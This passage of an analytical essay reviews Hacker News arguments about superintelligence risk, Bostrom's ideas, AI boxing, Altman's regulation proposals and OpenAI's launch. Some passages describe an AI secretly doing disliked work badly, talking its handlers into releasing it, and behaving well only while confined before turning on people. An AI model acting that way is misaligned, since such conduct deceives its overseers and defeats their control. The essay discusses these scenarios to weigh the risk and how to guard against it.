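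That is an appeal to authority, but Bostrom has an answer. In 2003 he accepted that a superintelligence could be better than people at moral reasoning, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning. Its designers would still determine its original motives, and an agent can know what is right without caring about it. In 2012 he considered the view that moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully understands them. He replied that even if this were true, a machine might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to understand those facts. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at getting what he wants.

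This refutes the claim that any smarter AI must be more moral, but not the weaker claim that the AIs people build will probably be fairly decent. Bostrom thought a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with humane values. That is plausible if programmers have to write the values out by hand, but much less clear for models that learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about right and wrong.

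HN users were still arguing about this a decade later. In a thread of 2 November 2025, *Why "everyone dies" gets AGI all wrong* (2025), the user "roughly" said he was more optimistic than most about beneficial AGI, but objected to the idea that compassion emerges from intelligence. He argued that compassionate people behave differently inside a corporation or an army, and that a soldier will bomb a village for the sake of his country's position. His example shows that circumstances can override compassion, a different worry from Bostrom's and arguably a more realistic one.

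A machine with moral concerns could also act on them in ways its developers did not want. If it disapproved of a task, it might refuse openly or secretly do the work badly. That possibility counts against mariusz79's assumption that a machine that understands a task will do it as people intend.

### Whether people could keep a machine disconnected

Another objection on ggreer's list was that people could keep the AI in an "air-gapped simulated environment", on computers with no connection to any outside network. Programmers had good reason to think of this, because air gaps are a standard way to protect sensitive systems.

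Bostrom wrote in one sentence of his 2003 paper that a superintelligence able to communicate only by text might persuade its handlers to release it. On 21 July 2015 nemo1618 likewise wrote that most of the obvious ways of containing such an AI were "easily thwarted". He linked to what he called an eerie example, Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, which Bostrom had also cited. In 2002 Yudkowsky played a confined AI in two text conversations, each with a volunteer as gatekeeper. Both volunteers let him out, although they were free to refuse.

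Two conversations are very little evidence, particularly as Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret and the gatekeepers had nothing real to lose. But they show that a person who feels sure he would refuse may be wrong. The deeper difficulty is that people build an AI to use its answers. It is safe but worthless if nobody acts on anything it produces, and once engineers build the machines it designs or run the code it writes, it can affect the world without a network connection.

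Testing the AI inside its box would not prove it safe either, because it might behave well only while it was confined. Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that an AI calculating pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced the most digits, then destroy them once it expected that to produce more.

Bostrom still counted boxing among the possible solutions. In another article for the IEET, Danaher explained that Bostrom divided these into limits on what an AI can do and ways of shaping what it wants. Boxing is one of the limits, as are tripwires, which shut a system down when it shows signs of danger. People would need to put either kind of solution in place before the AI became superintelligent, because afterwards they might be unable to impose it. One commenter in HN Books thought people could always use an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that destroys electronics, as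 a last resort. But software is easy to copy, so the pulse would have to reach every copy, and it would also destroy much that people depend on.

### chubot's case for plant-like machines

On 19 April 2015, chubot posted the most considered rejection of Bostrom's argument in the comments on Hacker News Books. He had read past the beginning only because Bostrom admits in the preface that the book is probably "seriously mistaken in a number of ways", an admission chubot found intellectually honest. But he thought Bostrom had built 300 pages of analysis on a flawed premise.

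He correctly identified the premise of the whole discussion, which as far as he could tell was the distinction between final and instrumental goals. He linked to Bostrom's 2012 paper and summarised the paperclip maximizer fairly. He dismissed the threat because he found the path to such a machine incredible and because he expected people to build very useful special-purpose AIs. He imagined many benign, "plant-like" intelligences that would take in vast amounts of information and produce ingenious answers no human could have thought of. He wrote that this didn't imply they would have any motivation to take over the world.

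He wanted people to think instead about the problems that special-purpose AI would cause, including people's growing dependence on computers. Such systems would collect everyone's personal data and shape their behaviour, and he could easily imagine a company like Facebook or Google deciding to sway an election.

*Superintelligence 12* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker making a similar point, that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". This is very nearly Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis. Pinker and chubot inferred that an intelligent machine need not want power, while Bostrom inferred that it need not want anything good, and that power would help it get almost anything it wanted badly enough. Pinker's point also undermines the hope that intelligence brings morality, so a sceptic can't easily argue both.

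chubot and Bostrom disagreed mainly about what people would build. A system that answers a question and stops has little use for the world's resources. In 2003 Bostrom had granted that specialised superintelligences might be feasible, but he expected a general one to be capable of making its own plans. Developers have since put great effort into general-purpose agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, because customers want the work done, not just an ingenious answer. chubot's prediction was wrong, but his worry about data and elections was justified. In 2018 Facebook said that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica might have improperly obtained data on up to 87 million of its users, although in that case an outside firm misused the data and Facebook had not decided to sway an election.

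Other readers disagreed about the book's quality. drtse4 was "quickly getting bored" with it on 2 September 2014, while enoch_r called it one of the most unsettling books he had read. On 14 November 2016 T-A summarised its question as whether an almighty entity that didn't share human values could be a problem, and its answer as "Gosh, yes!"

philipkglass, who found the book "watery", had a more interesting complaint on 23 December 2016. As he remembered it, Bostrom begins by treating AI as an attempt to approximate an ideal agent that weighs every possible action by its expected result. Much later he shows that such an agent could turn any request into a reason to convert the universe into computing hardware. To philipkglass this showed that the starting assumption was a bad one, and he added that the leading researchers weren't trying to build such an agent anyway. A warning against a design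 is still useful to people who might otherwise choose it. But he was right that the more extreme examples depend on the design, and that Bostrom's readers could easily mistake them for predictions about AI in general.

### How much intelligence can achieve

All of this assumes that a sufficiently intelligent machine could overpower humanity. On 18 December 2015 mindcrime asked whether that was so. He accepted for the sake of argument that an AI could be smarter than people, but asked whether it would be comparable to a nuclear bomb, given how smart people already are and whatever limit there is on how smart a machine can be. He said he wasn't taking a side and hadn't yet read Bostrom's book. In August 2018 he listed it among the books he was still reading.

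The comparison also appeared that week in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which opens with the atomic bombs that H. G. Wells imagined in 1914. The essay was on HN's front page on 17 December with 149 points and 161 comments, according to *HN Time Capsule* (2015). The surviving text of mindcrime's comment doesn't identify the article he was discussing.

Nuclear weapons are a poor guide to how suddenly AI might become dangerous. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* accepts that they were an extremely abrupt advance in explosives, but warns against inferring that AI will advance as abruptly. The comparison is also weak on the point mindcrime raised, because physicists could calculate roughly how much energy a bomb would release before anyone built one, and nobody can do the equivalent for intelligence.

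Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion makes the uncertainty clearer. Brundage explains that it treats the rate at which intelligence grows as effort divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making further improvements. Suppose an AI improves itself, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, intelligence grows at a constant rate. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, suspected that the difficulty might rise exponentially, in which case progress would become very slow. He suggested that such a limit could explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, so if there is a limit, it doesn't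 seem to be at the human level, at least in mathematics.

AJ007 had recommended Bostrom's book in 2014, but on 17 December 2015 he raised two difficulties with it. One was that the speed of light, the supply of energy and the materials available for computers all limit what an AI can do. These limits are real, but a machine could far surpass people without coming near them. The fastest human nerve signals, for example, travel at about 120 metres a second, and light is more than two million times faster.

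He also didn't recall Bostrom giving much consideration to competition among AIs. Just as people no longer rely on a few mainframes, he wrote, there might be many AIs, each good at a narrow set of problems. Some problems, such as computer security and securities trading, change as people try to solve them, so even a very good AI might struggle with problems that other AIs were creating. In a passage Brundage quotes, the economist Robin Hanson similarly argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills with "no one place to improve it", so one project would be unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

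This is the best of the HN objections, and Bostrom had partly conceded it. He wrote in 2012 that rival superintelligences complicate the case for unlimited resource acquisition in ways nobody fully understood. Competition makes it less likely that a single machine with a foolish goal takes over everything. People might still be in danger, because a group of powerful AIs might compete for the resources people need. AJ007 himself thought the AIs' speed could be the largest challenge for humans.

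## Disputes over who was warning and what they proposed

Some HN users argued more about the people giving the warnings than about AI itself. Hawking was a physicist, Bostrom a philosopher, and Musk and Altman were businessmen. None of them did AI research for a living, so a sceptic could dismiss their alarm without reading their arguments. Other users distrusted the movement that had formed around AI risk, or disliked what its members wanted governments and laboratories to do.

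### The argument from credentials

On 2 December 2014, the day of Hawking's BBC interview, airmondii replied to someone who had complained of fearmongering, in a comment that Hacker News Books reproduces. airmondii was sure that Hawking and Musk were smarter and better informed about AI than either commenter, and couldn't see what the two men would "personally gain by raising the alarm".

Hawking's brilliance at physics is poor evidence that he understood AI. A better argument for taking his warning seriously is that he had no obvious reason to exaggerate, though he could still have been wrong.

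People on both sides appealed to credentials when it helped their case. The same day, cousin_it, who had worked for MIRI, complained that "that guy", apparently a sceptic, was no AI researcher. He added that many knowledgeable people in the industry took existential risk seriously, and that DeepMind had agreed to join Google only if Google set up an AI ethics board.

In an undated exchange in HN Books, users argued in more detail about what an expert would need to know. One accused people like Bostrom of "bikeshedding", programmers' slang for arguing about the trivial part of a problem because it is the only part one understands. The user finished, "Because if you can't do, fanfic." Someone replied that Stuart Russell took the arguments seriously, though this didn't settle the matter. The replier doubted that Bostrom or Yudkowsky could choose between two common designs of artificial neuron,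 but thought it hardly mattered, because one can work out what a capable agent with a given goal would do without knowing how anyone will build it.

That defence works well for Bostrom's argument about goals, which is the kind philosophers are trained to make, but poorly for any claim about speed. Altman's suggestion that progress might suddenly "go vertical" depends on how hard it is to improve AI software, and people who do that work know more about it than philosophers or investors do.

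### What AI researchers had said

On 25 February 2015, the day Altman published his first post, mychaelangelo recommended Bostrom's book and wondered how seriously academic computer scientists took the subject. That May, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, offered an answer in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He was replying to press articles that contrasted Musk and Hawking with "genuine A.I. researchers", who supposedly weren't worried. Alexander complained that these articles kept quoting the same few people, such as Ng and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory.

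He made his own list of leading professors and respected industry scientists in AI who had made several strong statements about a "near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". (The singularity usually means the point at which machines surpass people and begin to improve themselves.) The list named Alan Turing, I. J. Good and ten living researchers, including Russell and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s. Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, had said that future AIs "will not be under our control". David McAllester, whose work influenced the chess computer Deep Blue, called self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

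Because of the "and/or", the list mixes people who were worried with people who merely expected a singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, thought intelligent robots would replace humans as their evolutionary heirs, and he welcomed it. Alexander also chose people for their views, with suggestions from MIRI and FLI, so nobody can use his list to estimate what share of researchers agreed. But the list does include a few real experts who worried, which is enough to refute the claim he was answering, that no real expert did.

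Alexander concluded that the sceptics and those worried about AI both wanted "a couple of bright people" to start preliminary work, and that neither camp wanted to ban research. Among the sceptics, LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and far off, people should still think about it and design precautions. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft compared expecting a virtual receptionist to take over the world to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747, yet he considered even a small chance worth some effort. The two camps disagreed about urgency, particularly about whether an intelligence explosion could be too fast for people to respond. Alexander admitted that he saw less evidence than he would like that most researchers had understood that possibility.

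One reader, Harald K, compared the listed researchers to astrophysicists who believe in microbes on Mars, arguing that people who are optimistic about finding something are more likely to enter the field that looks for it. Alexander replied that he could accept this if the same critics did not also dismiss outsiders as ignorant, "because otherwise you’ve successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another reader, Steve Johnson, saw no inconsistency, since researchers and outsiders might be untrustworthy for different reasons. His logic was right, but someone who trusts neither group cannot argue from credentials and has to discuss AI itself.

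It has since become much harder to argue that the people worried about AI are all outsiders to the field. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun did not sign, and experts still disagree.

### The comparison with a cult

A ruder objection was that the people worried about AI resembled a cult. On 11 December 2015 jimrandomh told a user who had made the comparison either to avoid the word or to "stand behind the full connotations". He accused the user of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a mild one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one. The word "cult" suits such an argument because it can mean anything from a group with odd enthusiasms to one that exploits its members. jimrandomh then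 said he was a little closer to the situation and made a crude joke about how far Yudkowsky fell short of being a real cult leader. He recommended Bostrom's book to anyone who disliked Yudkowsky's style.

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made a much fuller case at a web conference in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. In his talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, he imagined visitors in funny robes who come to your door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. He said you could take the inside view and question them about their evidence, though they may out-argue you. Or you could take the outside view and conclude from their robes, their remote compound and their speaking in unison that they are a cult, however good their arguments sound.

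Cegłowski considered AI risk from both the inside and the outside. On the inside view, he doubted that intelligence gives as much power as Bostrom assumed. He argued that Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the emus in the 1930s. He also argued that Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a chip if they were stranded on a desert island, because much of what people call intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation. The island is the best of these examples, though an AI with customers, suppliers and an internet connection would not be isolated in that way. The emus are less convincing, since people have exterminated many other animals without trying to.

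He thought that belief in superintelligence looked from the outside like a religion for atheists. Believers expect to build something all-powerful that will be either benevolent or a devil, they feel that they must act at once, and "of course, they need money!" He counted four ways in which a superintelligence was supposed to make people immortal. He also thought that believers in Silicon Valley had begun to imitate the scheming machine they feared. His favourite example was Altman, who seemed to him "entranced by the idea of reinventing the world from scratch". Meanwhile, he argued, the industry was building a powerful surveillance system and doing nothing for the poor of California.

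The outside view is a sensible defence for someone who, like Cegłowski by his own account, is easily persuaded, but its answer depends on what the warnings are compared with. Urgency, high stakes and appeals for money are typical of doomsday cults, but also of campaigns against real dangers. Cegłowski's opening example is awkward for his argument. Before the first atomic test, physicists asked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. This was also an apocalyptic fear among a few very clever people, and they dealt with it by doing the calculation. As he pointed out, they could do so because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody understands intelligence that well, and that lack of understanding is hardly a reason to feel safer.

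HN users were divided. On 22 December 2016 kobayashi, apparently discussing the talk, wrote that the author had "disingenuously cherry-picked" his quotations from Bostrom and built a straw man, and told people to read the book first. The next day mundo defended the talk against a user who had attacked its "Argument From My Roommate", about a brilliant roommate who does nothing but smoke cannabis and play *World of Warcraft*. mundo was pretty sure the argument was a joke. He thought other points were fair, including the objection to "counting up all future human lives to justify your budget", though he admitted he was already sceptical.

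Cegłowski had called enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities "the hallmark of AI alarmism". The complaint is reasonable for some of Bostrom's passages, such as the one where future people's tears of joy refill the oceans every second. But the case for concern doesn't depend on such numbers. The most-cited AI researchers who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8 per cent, a risk that would matter a great deal even counting only people already alive.

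### Altman's plan for regulation

Bostrom and Hawking could be wrong without much practical consequence, but Altman wanted new laws. Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, wrote that technology was often over-regulated and that this case was different because the survival of humanity was in question. He asked every government to regulate the development of SMI. In the United States this would take a new agency, because the government had "broken all trust with the tech community". He made five proposals:

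1. Regulators would look for groups around the world that were training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without revealing how they worked.
2. Beyond a certain level of capability, developers would follow safety rules. They might have to work only on computers with no network connection, get human approval for each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code.
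3. The first SMI would have to do no direct or indirect harm to humanity. It would detect other SMIs under development, take no action against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world.
4. Governments would provide a lot of money for groups that complied, especially those doing safety research.
5. Governments would work out a longer-term plan for living with SMI. The most optimistic version he could think of was some kind of merger between humans and machines.

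Altman expected regulation to work mainly through funding, since most investors and large companies don't want to break major laws. He thought a well-funded team was more likely to invent advanced AI than a "lone wolf in a garage", and that American companies were far enough ahead to survive a little regulation.

Altman acknowledged that the safety rules would probably prevent only accidents, because people would always be the weak link, and that nobody knew how to implement the third proposal. Few companies would want to build the first SMI under that proposal anyway, because a machine that has no effect on the world except to detect rivals is of no use to the company that pays for it. The financial pressure would also not affect governments, which Altman expected to outspend any private company once they took SMI seriously. The first proposal is the most practical of the five, because inspectors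 can test what a system does without solving any philosophical problems.

One user in the undated HN Books discussion cited Altman's post as an example of what they were "rallying against". The user argued that nobody could say what hardware an AGI would need, or even which institution would want one enough to pay for it. They said people could not make policy about something they hadn't "the slightest idea how to build", and that the world needed more work on AGI. Another user agreed, writing, "We don't really need to start writing traffic rules for flying cars."

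A third user called that a terrible metaphor, arguing that if flying cars were coming soon, people would need airspace rules to prevent collisions, and that regulators were already discussing such rules for drones. Another said that the designers of email did not foresee that anyone could send millions of messages at almost no cost, and that by the time spam appeared it was too late to fix the protocol. A more moderate participant found the long-term argument persuasive but thought hasty regulation would still do more harm than good.

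The email example shows the value of foresight among designers, but not the value of a law. A legislator in 1982 would have been no more likely than the engineers to predict spam, and might have made the protocol harder to change. Still, the objection that nobody knew how to build an AGI applies much less to Altman's first proposal than to his third, because a government can watch for a technology it doesn't yet understand. Altman returned to the idea in May 2023, when he asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models.

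Altman's list of failed forecasts, "Technology predictions", was in effect a reply to the argument from credentials, because many of the people on it were experts. It included Lord Kelvin calling X-rays a hoax, Albert Einstein seeing no sign that nuclear energy would ever be obtainable, and Admiral William Leahy assuring President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Altman warned that some of the quotations were probably apocryphal. The last entry, the dismissal of SMI, had not yet failed when he included it. Altman also relied on experts himself. He thanked Dario Amodei most warmly for reading drafts of his two posts. Amodei was then an AI researcher at Baidu, where Ng was chief scientist, and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

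### The launch of OpenAI

On 11 December 2015 Altman and Musk announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory. The announcement topped HN's listing for the day, with 1,107 points and 376 comments, according to *HN Time Capsule*. An interview with both men by the journalist Steven Levy came second, with 344 points and 171 comments. The blogger pbokelly (2015) reposted the interview's opening in *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over*. In it, Levy wrote that the laboratory would make its results public and its patents royalty-free. OpenAI's backers included Musk, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon Web Services.

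Supporters hoped that a laboratory with no need to make money would serve everyone. The founders promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", in a statement that Conn (2015) reprinted for FLI in *OpenAI Announced*. In *OpenAI*, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel was amazed and delighted by the billion dollars for open-source AI, and he liked the founders' apparent flexibility about how to use it.

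Anyone could use what OpenAI gave away, so Levy asked the founders whether they would be empowering Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and that many AIs would probably contain the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could oppose a single dominant AI in the wrong hands. Six days later, AJ007's comment similarly described many AIs competing with one another. But Altman's post on regulation had assumed that the first SMI would matter enormously and had asked governments to slow down "the bad guys", whereas publishing everything would speed them up.

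Alexander pressed this point in "Should AI Be Open?", the essay that reached HN's front page on 17 December. He argued that if AI can go from harmless to overwhelming very quickly, many good AIs will not have time to restrain a bad one, and open research helps whoever is least careful. On this view, Altman's answer works only if progress is slow enough for the defenders to keep up.

OpenAI's founders soon accepted part of the objection in private. In January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk about the essay, saying that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that openness was useful in the meantime for recruiting. OpenAI published the email in 2024. The word "safely" in the launch statement had allowed for this, but a reader who took "open" literally in 2015 would not have expected it. The promise about money did not last either, as OpenAI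 set up a for-profit arm in 2019.

### Grading the comments ten years later

In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, had a language model grade old HN discussions for foresight. *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, 2025) covers the 30 front-page articles from each day of December 2015, 930 in all. A program sent each article and its comments to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which summarised the discussion, described what had happened since, picked the most prescient and most mistaken comments, and graded individual commenters from A+ to F. The model also scored each thread from 0 to 10 for how interesting it was in retrospect. The grading took about an hour and cost about $58.

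The OpenAI announcement scored 10 and the Levy interview 9. These are scores for interest, so they don't indicate whether the commenters were right.

The ranking of users in Karpathy's *Hall of Fame* (2025) is a doubtful guide to foresight. The user in sixth place had only three grades. Many of the high grades are for being correct about the past or the present, such as an A for an account of how the US Air Force changed its bombing tactics in the Second World War. One user got a C for submitting a link with no visible prediction.

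__rito__ posted the project to HN, where it drew 636 points and 261 comments within about two days. jasonthorsness and others enjoyed rereading the old threads, but some commenters were puzzled by their good grades. tptacek, who ranked second, found an A+ for a thread in which he had written about one sentence. kbenson, who had tried not to make predictions, was surprised to be on the list. 8organicbits pointed out that a grader who rewards only accuracy should give top marks to "the sun will rise tomorrow". A better test would give more credit for a correct prediction that most people had rejected.

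Karpathy used a single model to grade the comments and described no check of the grades by people. He also had a conflict of interest in the OpenAI threads, because he was a founding member of the company and used its model to grade comments about its launch. Nobody could yet grade the central prediction, whether superintelligence will destroy humanity, because superintelligence doesn't exist. The project is also limited as a record of the debate because it covers only December 2015. Hawking's BBC interview, Musk's gift and both of Altman's posts on machine intelligence came earlier, so the comments HN users made when those were news have no grades.
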